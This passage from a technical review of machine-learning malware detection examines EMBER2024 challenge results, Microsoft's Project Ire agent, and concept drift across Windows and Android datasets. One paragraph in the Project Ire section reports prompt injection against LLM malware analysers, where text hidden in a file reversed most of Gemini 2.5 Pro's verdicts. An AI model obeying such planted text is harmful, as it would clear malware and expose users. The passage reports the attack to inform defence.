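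The results of Basciano and colleagues provide a check on the method. In their detector, a language model answers 32 yes-or-no questions about each Windows program, and decision trees combine the answers with a score derived from the same model. The detector had a ROC AUC of 0.9946. From that figure alone, the bell curves predict a detection rate of 92% at a false positive rate of 1.45%, close to the actual 93.47%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, they predict 70%, but the detector caught only 59.15%. The method therefore seems reasonable near 1% and less reliable at the stricter settings that products need. For the challenge set, it predicts a detection rate of about 24% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

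Catching half of the malware that every scanner missed would be useful, but it would come with many false alarms. The final 12 weeks have 605 Windows challenge files and 270,000 benign Windows files. At these rates, the classifier would catch about 315 of the challenge files and wrongly flag 2,700 benign ones, which is almost nine false alarms for each extra detection. The ratio would be worse in ordinary use, where benign files are far more common.

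### Shared blind spots

The challenge set can't fairly compare a classifier with the scanners, because Joyce and colleagues chose only files that all 70 scanners missed on the first day. The scanners' combined detection rate for that day is therefore zero, and a classifier that flagged a single file would beat them all. It would be just as unfair to test the classifier only on files it had missed. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed about 16,700 malicious files in the ordinary test, and most of those were probably flagged by at least one scanner on the first day.

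What the challenge set can measure is whether the classifier and the scanners make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, knowing that every scanner had missed a file would reveal nothing about whether the classifier would miss it too:

P(classifier detects | every scanner missed) = P(classifier detects).

If the classifier shared no blind spots with the scanners, it would catch its usual 94.48%, or 5,966 of the 6,315 files. If it really catches about 52%, it finds around 3,300, and shared blind spots account for the shortfall of about 2,700. Its miss rate would then be 48% on files that all the scanners missed, up from its usual 5.5%.

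The classifier will inevitably miss some of the same files as commercial scanners, because many scanners also use static models, and encrypted code leaves any static model little to analyse. Malware developers who edit their programs until no scanner on VirusTotal flags them may also remove features that the classifier needs, even though they have never tested against it.

The classifier may also have learned some of the scanners' mistakes from its labels. Later detections corrected many of the early mistakes, but malware that vendors never recognised is still labelled benign.

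Challenge files may look more like benign software than most malware does. Raff and Kapoor found that 36% of the Windows challenge files had an obviously bad compile timestamp, compared with 48% of ordinary malicious test files and 33% of benign ones. If the challenge files also resemble benign files in other ways, both scanners and classifiers would tend to miss them.

### Older files and unrecognised malware

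Most of the challenge files date from the same period as the classifier's training data, so they do not fully test day-one detection. Of the 4,868 Windows files, 4,263 first appeared during the training year, and only 605 appeared after it. The classifier never trained on the challenge files, but it could train on relatives that appeared later. For example, a password stealer from October 2023 might have been in the challenge set while ten of its variants from the following spring were in the training set, correctly labelled. Joyce and colleagues excluded near-copies only if they came from the same week. The classifier might therefore do worse on evasive malware that is newer than all of its training data.

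Scoring the 605 later files separately would largely solve this problem. Raff and Kapoor did separate them, but to test whether a model could estimate when a file first appeared, not whether it was malicious. Many of these files seem to be recent. The median gap between compile timestamp and first submission was 127 days, compared with 2,682 days for the ordinary Windows test files. The gap was at most 30 days for 35% of these files, compared with 22% of the ordinary ones. Malware authors can falsify compile timestamps, but we would expect this pattern if scanners mostly missed newly built programs rather than old ones uploaded late.

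The challenge set also leaves out the malware that scanners find hardest to detect. A file enters only if five unrelated scanners eventually flag it. Malware that only three scanners flagged is absent from the benchmark, and malware that none flagged is among the benign files. Nobody knows how a classifier would do on these two groups, and there is no reason to assume it would catch half of them.

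Unrecognised malware among the files labelled benign can also lower the classifier's score. Suppose 303 of the 303,000 benign files, or 0.1%, are really malicious and the classifier gives them all very high scores. By the time it had caught 30% of the challenge set, about 1,900 files, its measured precision would be at most 86%, even if it had flagged no harmless programs. The same 303 files would make almost no difference on the ordinary test, where catching 30% of the malware means about 91,000 correct detections. Such mislabelling may explain some of the gap between 0.9971 and 0.5722. Older files push the challenge score up and malware mislabelled as benign pushes it down, but the published results don't show which effect is larger.

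### Project Ire

Microsoft selected hard files in a different way when it tested Project Ire, a prototype AI agent announced in August 2025. Ire does the work of a reverse engineer, who works out what a program does from its machine code. According to Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, automated tools first identify the file's type and structure and map the order in which its parts can run. A large language model then examines the program function by function, using decompilers (which translate machine code into something closer to readable source code) and other tools such as sandboxes. It records each finding in an evidence log. A separate tool checks the claims in Ire's report against that log and statements by human experts before Ire gives a verdict.

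The main test of Ire used nearly 4,000 files that none of Microsoft's automated systems could classify and that were waiting for expert review. All of them were newer than the language models' training data, so that data could not have included information about them. An earlier, easier test used Windows drivers, the programs that let Windows control hardware.

| Test | Precision | Detection rate | False positive rate |
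|---|---|---|---|
| Public Windows drivers | 0.98 | 83% | 2% |
| Files that automated systems could not classify | 0.89 | 26% | 4% |

The precision of 0.89 means that nearly nine in ten of the files the prototype flagged were malicious. The prototype missed about three-quarters of the malware. Help Net Security's *Project Ire* wrongly reported that the prototype had flagged nearly nine in ten malicious files.

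High precision was possible because so many of the files were malicious. The published precision, detection rate and false positive rate are consistent only if roughly 55% of the files were malware. On that basis, Ire caught about 570 of 2,200 malicious files and wrongly flagged about 70 of 1,800 benign ones. If only 1% of the files had been malware, the same detection and false positive rates would have given a precision of about 6%. The results therefore support using Ire on files that an analyst already has good reason to suspect, but not for scanning every file on a computer.

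The difference between 83% and 26% fits the pattern seen with the challenge set, where a detector did much worse on files that other systems could not handle. But the two tests also used different types of file, and the driver test may have been unusually easy, because its malicious drivers came from a public database of drivers that attackers use and its benign ones came from Windows Update. These figures also can't be used to rank Ire against the EMBER2024 classifier, because Microsoft's hard files are ones that its own systems could not settle either way, many of them benign, while the challenge files are all malware that none of about 70 scanners had flagged.

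Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* (June 2026) describes a variant of LOTUSLITE, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. The security company Acronis had already described the family, but its list of hashes did not include this file's. On 28 May, one of 72 scanners on VirusTotal flagged the file, and a week later seven of 70 did. Ire classified it as malicious in a single run, using only its decompiler-based tools. The variant's file names, registry entry and network message marker differed from those of Acronis's copy, but Ire's description of its behaviour closely matched Acronis's published description.

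This is one success, on a file that Microsoft's researchers already suspected because they had found it by searching VirusTotal for programs that behaved like LOTUSLITE. Measuring a detection rate would require many such files, mixed with benign ones. Microsoft does not appear to have published a detection rate for hard files since 2025, and its *Project Ire* page still lists the early driver results. The 26% figure comes from a prototype built on the language models of that time, so a current version could do considerably better.

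Text placed in a file can also mislead agents like Ire, a kind of attack that matters less for decision trees. The LOTUSLITE file contained "BelievemeIamMustang-Panda", a reference to a known hacking group, and Microsoft warned that such text can bias a language model's verdict. This bias can also help the attacker. Basciano and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers hid a passage in a part of the file that never runs. The passage presented the program as legitimate and reversed 30 of 35 verdicts by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

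## How fast detection falls on Windows and Android

Most of the malware in EMBER2024's challenge set first appeared during the classifier's training year, so the set is a poor test of how long a classifier stays useful. To measure that, researchers train a classifier once and test it, without retraining, on files from later months or years. On Android, classifiers tested this way missed about half of new malware within two or three years. On Windows they have usually lasted longer, but results vary even on the same dataset, from almost no decline in a year to a sudden tripling of the miss rate.

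### Drift and decay

Concept drift is a change over time in the files that a classifier meets, or in what their features reveal about whether they are malicious. Let *x* stand for a file's features, *y* for its label (malicious or benign), and *P*ₜ(*x*, *y*) for how common each combination is at time *t*. Then

*P*ₜ(*x*, *y*) = *P*ₜ(*x*) × *P*ₜ(*y* | *x*),

and drift means that at least one of the two factors on the right has changed since training. The first factor changes when some kind of file becomes more common, such as password stealers built with a new compiler. The second changes when the same features come to mean something else. For example, if ordinary software companies adopt a packer that only malware authors used before, its traces stop being good evidence of malware.

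Kan and colleagues use the term "time decay" for the fall in a model's performance that drift causes. Drift may cause little decay, since files can change in ways that don't affect the model's predictions. A score can also fall without drift, for example if the later test files came from a different source or researchers labelled them differently.

Harang and Ducau (2018), who worked at the security company Sophos, wanted to know how fast malware writers update their programs under pressure from defenders. In *Measuring the speed of the Red Queen's Race*, they used the decline in trained models' performance over time to measure drift in malware. This decline is a good measure of drift only if the files' dates, sources and labels are sound.

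### Android

In their realistic test, Kan and colleagues trained DREBIN on Android apps from 2014 and ran it unchanged on apps through the end of 2018. The table gives its AUT, based on monthly F1 scores, for each quarter and year.

| Test year | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 2016 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
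| 2017 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 2018 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.39 |

DREBIN's score held steady for nine months, fell by more than half over the next eighteen, and partly recovered before collapsing at the end of 2018. The model was not retrained, so any recovery must come from changes in the apps. Some of the rises and falls may be noise, particularly in late 2016, when the archive that supplied the apps had collected fewer than usual.

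At first, DREBIN's errors were almost entirely missed malware. Over the first two years, its monthly precision averaged 0.85, but it caught an average of only 49% of malicious apps. False alarms became more common later, rising from 596 benign apps wrongly flagged in the first two years to 2,605 in the last two. Over all four years, DREBIN missed 13,251 of roughly 20,000 malicious apps. It used its default boundary between the two classes rather than a threshold set for a chosen false positive rate, and its false positive rate over the four years works out at about 1.8%.

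Most of the loss seems to come from the model's age rather than from later apps being harder to classify. A version of DREBIN retrained every month had an AUT of 0.79 over the same four years, compared with 0.50 for the frozen version.

In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested frozen models over a much longer period. Their benchmark has 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except for 2015, for which the archive had no usable entries. They trained four types of model on apps from 2013 and 2014, using the same kinds of features as DREBIN, and held back the last month of each year to test the models without drift. The table shows the results for gradient-boosted trees built with LightGBM.

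| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | Benign apps wrongly flagged | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 and December 2014 | 0.975 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0.996 |
| 2016–2017 | 0.595 | 50.5% | 1.9% | 0.741 |
| 2018–2025 | 0.472 | 64.1% | 1.3% | 0.780 |

The top row slightly overstates how well the model handles new apps, because the December 2013 apps are older than the training apps from 2014. Even so, the miss rate rose from about one malicious app in 60 to one in two, while the false positive rate fell slightly. The model had become more likely to classify any new app as benign. Haque and colleagues suggest that the false positive rate stayed low because benign apps changed less than malicious ones.

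F1 varied widely between years, which the averages don't show. For 2016–2017, its standard deviation across years and repeated runs was 0.28. F1 dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, was higher in 2019–2022 than in 2018, and dropped again between 2023 and 2024. So a model trained on apps from 2014 was more accurate on some apps from 2021 than on apps from 2018.

Differences in the share of malware from year to year probably explain a little of this pattern. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and benign apps but could not find enough malware for 2017 or for 2023 to 2025. F1 falls when malware makes up a smaller share of the apps, even if the miss rate and false positive rate stay the same. At the rates in the middle row, F1 would be 0.65 if half the apps were malware and 0.60 if a tenth were. That difference is much too small to explain the fall from 0.975.

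Detection fell in a different pattern when Haque and colleagues trained the same type of model, LightGBM, on 2012 apps from the older APIGraph dataset. The model missed 22% of the malware from 2013, 48% from 2014, and 45% from 2015 to 2018. Nearly all the decline came in the first two years. APIGraph counts an app as malware only if at least 15 scanners flag it, while LAMDA requires four, so the two tests differ in the kinds of malware they include as well as the years they cover.

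### Two pictures from one Windows dataset

The best evidence on how fast Windows models get worse at detecting new malware comes from the BODMAS dataset. Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues built it because earlier public collections lacked recent, dated malware with reliable family names (*BODMAS*, 2021). It has 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign programs from August 2019 to September 2020. About half of the malware is trojans and 29% is worms (*MeLeMaD*, 2025). Each file comes with the date it first appeared on VirusTotal (*Addressing malware family concept drift with triplet autoencoder*, 2025) and 2,381 static features in an earlier version of the EMBER format.

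Saul and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees on data through September 2019 and found that F1 on the BODMAS dataset fell from 0.975 to 0.91 over the following year. They set the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1% on files from October, then kept both the model and the threshold fixed.

Detection fell sharply in the last three months of the test. Combining Saul and colleagues' figures for known and new families shows that the model missed between 2% and just over 5% of all malware each month from October 2019 to June 2020, then 10% in July, 15% in August and 17% in September. Its detection rate averaged 93.6% over the test months, which obscures this late decline. The false positive rate averaged 0.1%, as intended. Saul and colleagues note that Yang and colleagues' original experiments had shown a similar drop in detection.

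Canale also trained gradient-boosted trees on BODMAS, but used three months of files and tested on the next eleven. The model hardly aged as measured by ROC AUC, which never fell below 0.9986, but the threshold Canale had set for a false positive rate of 0.1% produced rates of 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.62%, a company that scans 100,000 benign files a day would get 620 false alarms a day instead of the 100 expected at the 0.1% target, even though the model still ranks malicious files above benign ones almost perfectly. However, the 0.62% estimate is based on few errors. If BODMAS's benign files are spread evenly over its 14 months, each month has about 5,500, so the target rate would produce five or six false alarms a month, while the worst month had about 34. That is too many to be chance if the files are independent, but many of them could be slightly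 different versions of one benign program.

Canale's result also casts doubt on a common shortcut in Windows research. *LFreeDA* (2025), which tests detectors on Windows malware month by month, had no dates for its benign files and assumed that benign software changes little over time. If a fixed threshold can produce six times the intended false alarms within a year, a test that dates only the malware can miss an important part of the decline.

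### Why the two pictures differ

The choice of metric explains much of the contrast. ROC AUC measures how well a model ranks malicious files above benign ones across all thresholds. Saul and colleagues' test calculates F1 at one very strict threshold, a score of 0.983. If drift lowers a malicious file's score from 0.99 to 0.95, the model misses the file and F1 falls. The AUC barely changes, because the file still scores higher than nearly every benign file.

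The bell-curve approximation used for EMBER2024's challenge set shows how far apart the two measures can be. An AUC of 0.9986 corresponds to a distance of *d* = 4.23 between the centres of the benign and malicious curves. The detection rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% is then

Φ(*d* − 3.09) = Φ(1.14) ≈ 87%.

A model can therefore have an AUC of 0.9986 and still miss about one malicious file in eight at that setting. Saul and colleagues' model caught about 83% of malicious files in its worst month, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.998 on the same curves. By this rough estimate, the AUCs of the model that seemed to collapse and the model that seemed not to age differ by less than 0.001.

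The thresholds also became miscalibrated in opposite directions. In Canale's test, benign files in some months scored higher than the threshold allowed for, which raised the false positive rate. Accepting more false positives also helps keep the detection rate up. On the same curves, a model with an AUC of 0.9986 would catch 87% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.1% and 96% at 0.62%. Canale's figures for known and unseen families imply that the model caught at least 92% of malware every month. The extra false positives may explain some of that apparent durability, but we cannot tell how much without knowing whether the months with the most false positives also had the malware that was hardest to detect.

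Canale's model probably also trained on more files. Saul and colleagues used 4,307 malicious and 7,006 benign files, while three of BODMAS's 14 months would hold about 29,000 files if they were spread evenly. Training on three months also gives a model a better chance of seeing each malware family before the test begins.

The files also differed, because Saul and colleagues kept only those with usable VirusTotal sandbox reports so that they could compare static features with behaviour. This left 87% of the malware but only 53% of the benign files. The remaining benign files may not be typical of the ones removed, and the researchers used them both to train the model and to set the threshold.

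It would be easy to separate these explanations by training one model on each window, testing both on the same files, and reporting the detection and false positive rates for each month. Until someone does this, the safest reading is that a BODMAS model kept ranking files well for a year, but a fixed strict threshold became unreliable sooner.

### Longer gaps on Windows

BODMAS covers little more than a year. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) tested 30 Windows detectors over a longer span. They trained every detector on about 600,000 programs from 2017 or earlier and, where possible, set its threshold to give a false positive rate of 1%. They tested the detectors on Speakeasy, a collection of 125,921 programs, divided into ten four-month periods from January 2019 to April 2022.

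| Model | Input | F1 on held-out files from 2017 or earlier | Average F1, 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| NGramConv | Raw bytes | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| BBDnn | First 100 kilobytes | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| MalConv | First two megabytes | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| ResNet18 | Program drawn as a picture | 0.97 | 0.52 |

The trees and MalConv started with similar accuracy, but the trees kept far more of it. All the models were tested on the same files, so this ranking is fairly trustworthy. It also agrees with Canale's test on programs built with an unfamiliar compiler, where MalConv failed and the trees did not.

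The fall from 0.99 to 0.78 is a poor measure of ageing. Ponte and colleagues shuffled the older files before dividing them into training and test sets, which tends to inflate the starting score. The later files also came from a different collection, so the fall reflects both age and the change of source.

The dates are doubtful as well. Only a third of the Speakeasy programs were on VirusTotal, and only 7% of those had a first-seen date. VirusTotal also records when a file was first submitted, but for 45% of the programs that date was later than the date they were collected for Speakeasy. Ponte and colleagues therefore used compile timestamps, after discarding implausible ones, although Raff and Kapoor found such timestamps a poor guide to a program's age.

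The Speakeasy files were also all collected in January and April 2022. The "2019" group contains programs that had a 2019 timestamp and were still around in 2022, which is not the same as the set of programs a scanner would have met in 2019. We would therefore not expect scores to decline steadily, and Ponte and colleagues found that the scores of the six best models rose and fell from one period to the next. The benchmark is best read as showing how 2017 models perform on files collected in 2022.

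Karbab (2026), in *AsmRAG*, dated programs by when they were first seen and found a smoother decline. Karbab trained gradient-boosted trees on EMBER features of programs first seen before June 2022. Testing began in June 2023, a year after the training data ended.

| Test period | F1 |
|---|---|
| June–September 2023 | 0.948 |
| October 2023–January 2024 | 0.936 |
| February–May 2024 | 0.922 |
| June–December 2024 | 0.905 |

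The model lost 4.3 points over about 18 months. A model that reads programs as images lost 3.4 points, from 0.932 to 0.898. Karbab's own system, which looks up similar pieces of code in a database of known programs, lost 1.7 points, from 0.968 to 0.951.

This probably underestimates how fast a model would age in use, because Karbab removed all packed programs and kept malware from only 17 families, many of them long established, such as Ramnit and Sality. The test therefore covers gradual change within familiar families and leaves out most of the new ones a scanner would encounter. It is also fairly small, since the four periods together contain a fifth of a collection of 40,814 programs, or about 2,000 each.

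Kan and colleagues ran an earlier Windows test on the 2017 and 2018 EMBER datasets, training gradient-boosted trees on the first three months of 2017 and testing them on the next 21 months. The AUT was 0.80. Most of the decline in performance came in January 2018, when the detection rate fell abruptly. F1 then settled at a lower level.

That drop reflects how the dataset was built more than how malware changed. The 2018 edition of EMBER was deliberately built with more evasive malware, which made the test harder. A real scanner would not have met the same sudden change that January. A reader who didn't know this could easily mistake the drop for an unusually clear case of concept drift.

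### Why Android rates do not carry over to Windows

Frozen Android models have generally declined further than Windows ones, and Kan and colleagues concluded that Windows malware drifts less. Their explanation is that Android apps come from many stores and developers and mobile technology changes quickly, while Windows programs depend on an operating system with a longer development cycle.

The Android and Windows features also age differently. Kan and colleagues selected the 10,000 most useful DREBIN features using apps from 2014, so their frozen model has no feature for a system function that Android introduced in 2016. Malware authors can also disguise the sources of such features. Haque and colleagues cite SoumniBot, a trojan that obfuscates its manifest, the file that declares an Android app's permissions and components. By contrast, many EMBER features, such as byte counts, entropy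 and section sizes, have a meaningful value for any Windows program, however new.

The type of model is a less likely explanation. DREBIN is a simple linear classifier, but the gradient-boosted trees in LAMDA also missed half of the malware from 2016 and 2017. Trees of the same type did much better on BODMAS.

Differences in method could still explain much of the gap between platforms. Kan and colleagues required 40 scanner detections for Windows malware but only four for Android malware, which probably made the Windows malware easier to classify. The Android tests also cover four to eleven years after training, while the BODMAS tests cover about one. Over the first nine months, DREBIN's AUT stayed within 0.01 of its starting value and Saul and colleagues' model was also stable, although DREBIN started from a much lower score.

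A fair comparison would use the same labelling rule, share of malware, length of training and false positive rate on both platforms. Nobody appears to have run one, so LAMDA's miss rate of 64% is no basis for predicting how a Windows classifier will perform after several years.

### Why there is no single half-life

The table sets the main results side by side.

| Test | Training files | Test files | Threshold | Result |
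|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, Android | 2014 | 2015–2018 | Model's default | Yearly AUT from 0.72 to 0.39 |
| LAMDA, Android | 2013–2014 | 2016–2025 | No set FPR | Miss rate from 2% to 64% |
| BODMAS, one training month | September 2019 and earlier | Following year | 0.1% FPR | F1 from 0.975 to 0.91 |
| BODMAS, three training months | Late 2019 | Following 11 months | 0.1% FPR | AUC at least 0.9986, actual FPR up to 0.62% |
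| EXE-Bench trees, Windows | 2017 and earlier | 2019–2022 | 1% FPR | F1 from 0.99 to an average of 0.78 |
| 17 Windows families | Before June 2022 | June 2023–December 2024 | No set FPR | F1 from 0.948 to 0.905 |
| EMBER, Windows | Early 2017 | Following 21 months | No set FPR | AUT of 0.80 |

It would be convenient to turn these results into a half-life, the time a model takes to lose half of its detection rate. A half-life makes sense only if the model loses the same fraction of its performance in every equal period, as a radioactive substance does:

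detection rate after time *t* = starting rate × 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *h* is the half-life. None of the longer tests looks like this. Applying the same formula to DREBIN's F1, the decline from 2015 to 2016 implies a half-life of about two years. The scores for 2017 and 2018 are equal, which implies that the model would last for ever. The last two quarters of 2018 imply a half-life of about six weeks. On BODMAS, Saul and colleagues' model showed no clear decline for nine months and then lost detection at a rate that would halve it in about 15 months.

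Chow and colleagues' one-year tests of DREBIN showed that the measured rate of decline also depends on the start date. By contrast, detection stayed high in an SE Labs test, where the Cylance model stopped nearly all of a small sample of threats up to 33 months newer than the model.

A short test can therefore make a model look more durable than it is. EMBER2024's test covers only the first twelve weeks after training, and a nine-month test of Saul and colleagues' model would have missed its entire decline. It would be more useful to report the month in which a model first exceeds an error limit that its user cares about than to report a half-life. For example, Saul and colleagues' model exceeded a 10% miss rate in July 2020, ten months after training. Canale's model exceeded a 0.2% false positive rate during at least two months, even though its AUC remained almost perfect.

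### The lead over an updated scanner

Nearly all of these experiments compare a model with its own earlier performance. But someone deciding whether to keep an old classifier needs to know how much better it performs on new files than a scanner whose vendor has kept updating it.

A classifier's lead over a scanner can grow even as the classifier gets worse, because new malware may also be harder for the scanner. Suppose a new classifier catches 94% of malware on the day it first appears and a scanner catches 80%. A year later the classifier has lost 12 points, as Saul and colleagues' model did, and catches 82%. If the scanner still catches 80% of new malware on the first day, the classifier's lead has shrunk from 14 points to two. If the scanner now catches only 65%, the lead has grown to 17 points.

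Telling these cases apart requires the scanners' verdicts from the day each file appeared, as well as the curve of the classifier's decline. The published results on BODMAS, LAMDA and Speakeasy do not compare the frozen models with such verdicts. The tests involving commercial products do not provide this comparison either, because Miller and colleagues retrained their classifier every week, AV-Comparatives froze every product, and SE Labs included no rivals. Joyce and colleagues saved first-day verdicts for EMBER2024, but their test ends well before their model reaches the age at which the BODMAS model began to fail.

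## New variants and new families as causes of the decline

A falling detection rate can have several causes, and the rate alone does not identify which one is responsible. Malware authors may have altered existing programs, new families may have appeared, families that were always hard to detect may have become more common, or benign software may have changed. On BODMAS, most of the extra misses came from families that the model had trained on, although researchers often blame new families. In the most detailed Android study, one new family and one old one caused most of the decline.

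### What can raise the miss rate

A classifier's miss rate for a month is an average over malware families, in which common families count for more:

miss rate = Σ (family's share of the month's malware × miss rate on that family).

The total can rise because variants of a family become harder to detect, because a new family that is hard to detect appears, or because families that the classifier already detected poorly make up a larger share of the malware. Benign software is not counted in the total. It affects false positives and lowers detection only if someone has to raise the threshold because there are too many false alarms.

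*FARM* (2026), a study of Windows malware, calls the arrival of new families "label drift" and change within existing families "covariate drift". A family can change even if nobody is trying to evade detection. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) repeats a distinction from 2012 between three kinds of evolution. Natural evolution happens when malware writers fix bugs or add functions, environmental evolution when a new compiler or library alters the finished file, and polymorphic evolution when malware writers deliberately disguise their programs.

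### Monthly misses on BODMAS

Saul and colleagues published their static model's miss rates separately for seen families, which have at least one file in the training data, and new families, which have none. The last column of the table combines their figures into a miss rate for all malware.

| Month | Misses, seen families | Misses, new families | New families' share of malware | Misses, all malware |
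|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2019 | 3.64% | 50.34% | 3.41% | 5.2% |
| Nov 2019 | 3.16% | 46.67% | 3.52% | 4.7% |
| Dec 2019 | 1.65% | 25.33% | 2.02% | 2.1% |
| Jan 2020 | 3.76% | 34.38% | 3.19% | 4.7% |
| Feb 2020 | 3.61% | 29.45% | 3.66% | 4.6% |
| Mar 2020 | 4.16% | 24.40% | 3.62% | 4.9% |
| Apr 2020 | 2.92% | 10.18% | 5.17% | 3.3% |
| May 2020 | 3.41% | 11.07% | 12.69% | 4.4% |
| Jun 2020 | 4.81% | 8.20% | 6.83% | 5.0% |
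| Jul 2020 | 11.13% | 7.46% | 23.23% | 10.3% |
| Aug 2020 | 14.43% | 18.50% | 9.15% | 14.8% |
| Sep 2020 | 15.32% | 26.96% | 15.07% | 17.1% |

In October 2019, the model missed half of the files from new families, but these were so rare that they added only 1.7 percentage points to the total:

0.9659 × 3.64% + 0.0341 × 50.34% = 3.5% + 1.7% = 5.2%.

The same sum for September 2020 is

0.8493 × 15.32% + 0.1507 × 26.96% = 13.0% + 4.1% = 17.1%.

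Total misses therefore rose by 11.8 points. Seen families supplied 9.5 of these, or about four-fifths.

New families became more common over the year but also easier to detect, so their effects on the decline partly cancel out. We can separate these effects by changing one quantity at a time and holding the others at the average of their October and September values. Worse detection of seen families adds 10.6 points to the decline, the larger share of new families adds 3.4, and better detection of new families subtracts 2.2.

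The model was frozen, so it can't have got better at recognising new families. The new families that arrived later must have looked more like its training data. In July 2020, new families made up almost a quarter of the malware, and the model missed a smaller share of their files than of files from seen families. Some of the monthly differences are also noise. For example, December's rate for new families comes from only about 75 files.

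The miss rate on seen families can rise even if those families don't change, because the ones a model often misses can become more common. Suppose a model consistently misses 2% of family A and 40% of family B. If B grows from 4% to 35% of the malware from these two families, the combined miss rate rises from 3.5% to 15.3%. Separating the effect of this shift from that of new variants would require monthly miss rates for each family, which Saul and colleagues do not report.

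Trident's behavioural rules missed between 3% and 7% of files from seen families every month, with no jump in the later months. Whatever made these files harder for the static model to detect seems to have affected their appearance more than their behaviour.

### The full dataset

Yang and colleagues ran the original version of this experiment on all of BODMAS, including files without sandbox reports. Saul and colleagues describe their result as consistent with Yang's result, but the decline in the original experiment was much smaller.

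| | Oct 2019 | Sep 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, seen families | 3.39% | 5.78% |
| Misses, new families | 43.04% | 16.35% |
| Misses, all malware | 4.77% | 7.23% |

Seen families accounted for about 70% of this rise. New families were harder to detect than seen ones every month, including July 2020, when the model missed 6.80% of new families and 5.16% of seen ones. The reversal in Saul and colleagues' table may therefore depend on which files they kept.

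Both models trained on a similar amount of malware, but Yang and colleagues had about 17,600 benign files from before October 2019, while Saul and colleagues had 7,006. This difference could matter a lot, because a strict threshold depends on the few benign files with the highest scores. Families seen in training account for most of the rise in both experiments, but the size of the rise is much less certain.

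Yang and colleagues also tested four models trained on older collections. All four did poorly in August and September 2020, the months when the BODMAS models did worst. Yet the model trained on EMBER files from 2017 and 2018 had a higher F1 score in June 2020 (0.978) than in October 2019 (0.949). If age alone caused the decline, we would expect scores to fall more steadily and models of different ages to do poorly in different months. More likely, the malware that arrived in late summer 2020 was unusually different from earlier malware.

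### The case for new families

A file from a new family is clearly harder to detect than one from a family seen in training, at least on BODMAS. New families' share of the malware in Saul and colleagues' test also rose from about 3% to 15% in a year, and it would presumably keep rising if the model went longer without retraining. At the miss rates of September 2020, new families would cause half of all misses once they made up 36% of malware. The finding that seen families cause more of the misses may therefore hold for the first year but not for the third.

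New families have a much larger effect on models that name a file's family. He, Lei and colleagues (2024) write in *Dream* that changes in malware, especially new families, can reduce classification accuracy to nearly random levels. This can easily happen because a model that knows ten families must misname every file from an eleventh. Yang and colleagues trained such a model on ten families and counted an answer as correct if the true family was among the model's top two or three guesses. Accuracy was above 98% on the ten families but about 20% to 60% on all malware.

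A detector doesn't have this problem, because it only has to recognise that a file is malicious. For example, the Sfone family had 52 files in the BODMAS training month, then 2,491 in May and June 2020, about a quarter of all malware in those months. Yang and colleagues think this surge caused a drop in naming accuracy, but their detector missed only 3.5% of malware in May and 2.6% in June.

### Two families on Android

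In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023) give the most direct evidence on how new families affect detection. They used the Transcendent dataset of Android apps from 2014 to 2018 and kept only its five largest malware families. They trained a linear model on DREBIN's features from the first six months of apps. For each later month, they trained a second model on the same data plus half of that month's apps, then tested both models on the other half. Malware that only the second model caught showed which families the first could no longer recognise.

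The gap between the models widened most in months 25, 31 and 52. In month 25, the second model's advantage came from one family, Airpush. In the other two months, it came from Airpush and Dnotua. Dnotua was new, with no apps in the first six months, but Airpush had been in the training data from the start.

Adding some of the later Dnotua apps to the original training set improved detection a lot, but F1 still fell in some months. *Beyond the TESSERACT* later cited work on Transcendent as showing that new families are a major cause of drift. That is true of Dnotua, but it leaves out Airpush. The study also doesn't cover the many smaller families that the researchers removed, and new families often start small.

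Dnotua was a new family, but the second model recognised it mainly by two features that the original model already had and gave little weight. One was the web address of Google Tag Manager, a legitimate tool for tracking and advertising, which occurred in 89% of Dnotua apps and 39% of benign ones. The other was a command that starts a background service, which occurred in 88% of Dnotua apps and 6% of benign ones. Training on Dnotua apps raised the weights of these features from 0.7 to 42 and from 0.6 to 34, respectively.

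Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Is It Overkill?*, found a similar pattern over seven years of Android apps. They retrained one model every month using a fixed list of 20,000 features, chosen from the first three months of 2015, and another using a list they updated each month. The two performed almost identically through 2021, although the number of distinct features in the data grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million. By the end, only about 2,100 features on the fixed list still occurred in any app.

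The same comparison on Windows programs from 2017 and 2018 also showed almost no difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that models decline mainly because familiar features become more or less common, or change in meaning. This weakens the explanation that old models decline quickly on Android because they have no features for newly introduced system functions.

### Changes inside a family

Chow and colleagues trained a separate model for each of five families, using benign apps and that family's early malware, then tested each model on later apps from all five to see how much each family had changed. For Dnotua, "early" meant the first months in which it was common. For each family, the table shows how well its own model detected its later apps and the best result from a model trained on a different family.

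| Family | Detected by its own model | Best result from another family's model |
|---|---|---|
| Revmob | 100% | 7.1% (Kuguo) |
| Dnotua | 98.7% | 1.2% (Kuguo) |
| Dowgin | 84.0% | 61.2% (Kuguo) |
| Airpush | 51.4% | 19.0% (Kuguo) |
| Kuguo | 36.8% | 93.7% (Dowgin) |

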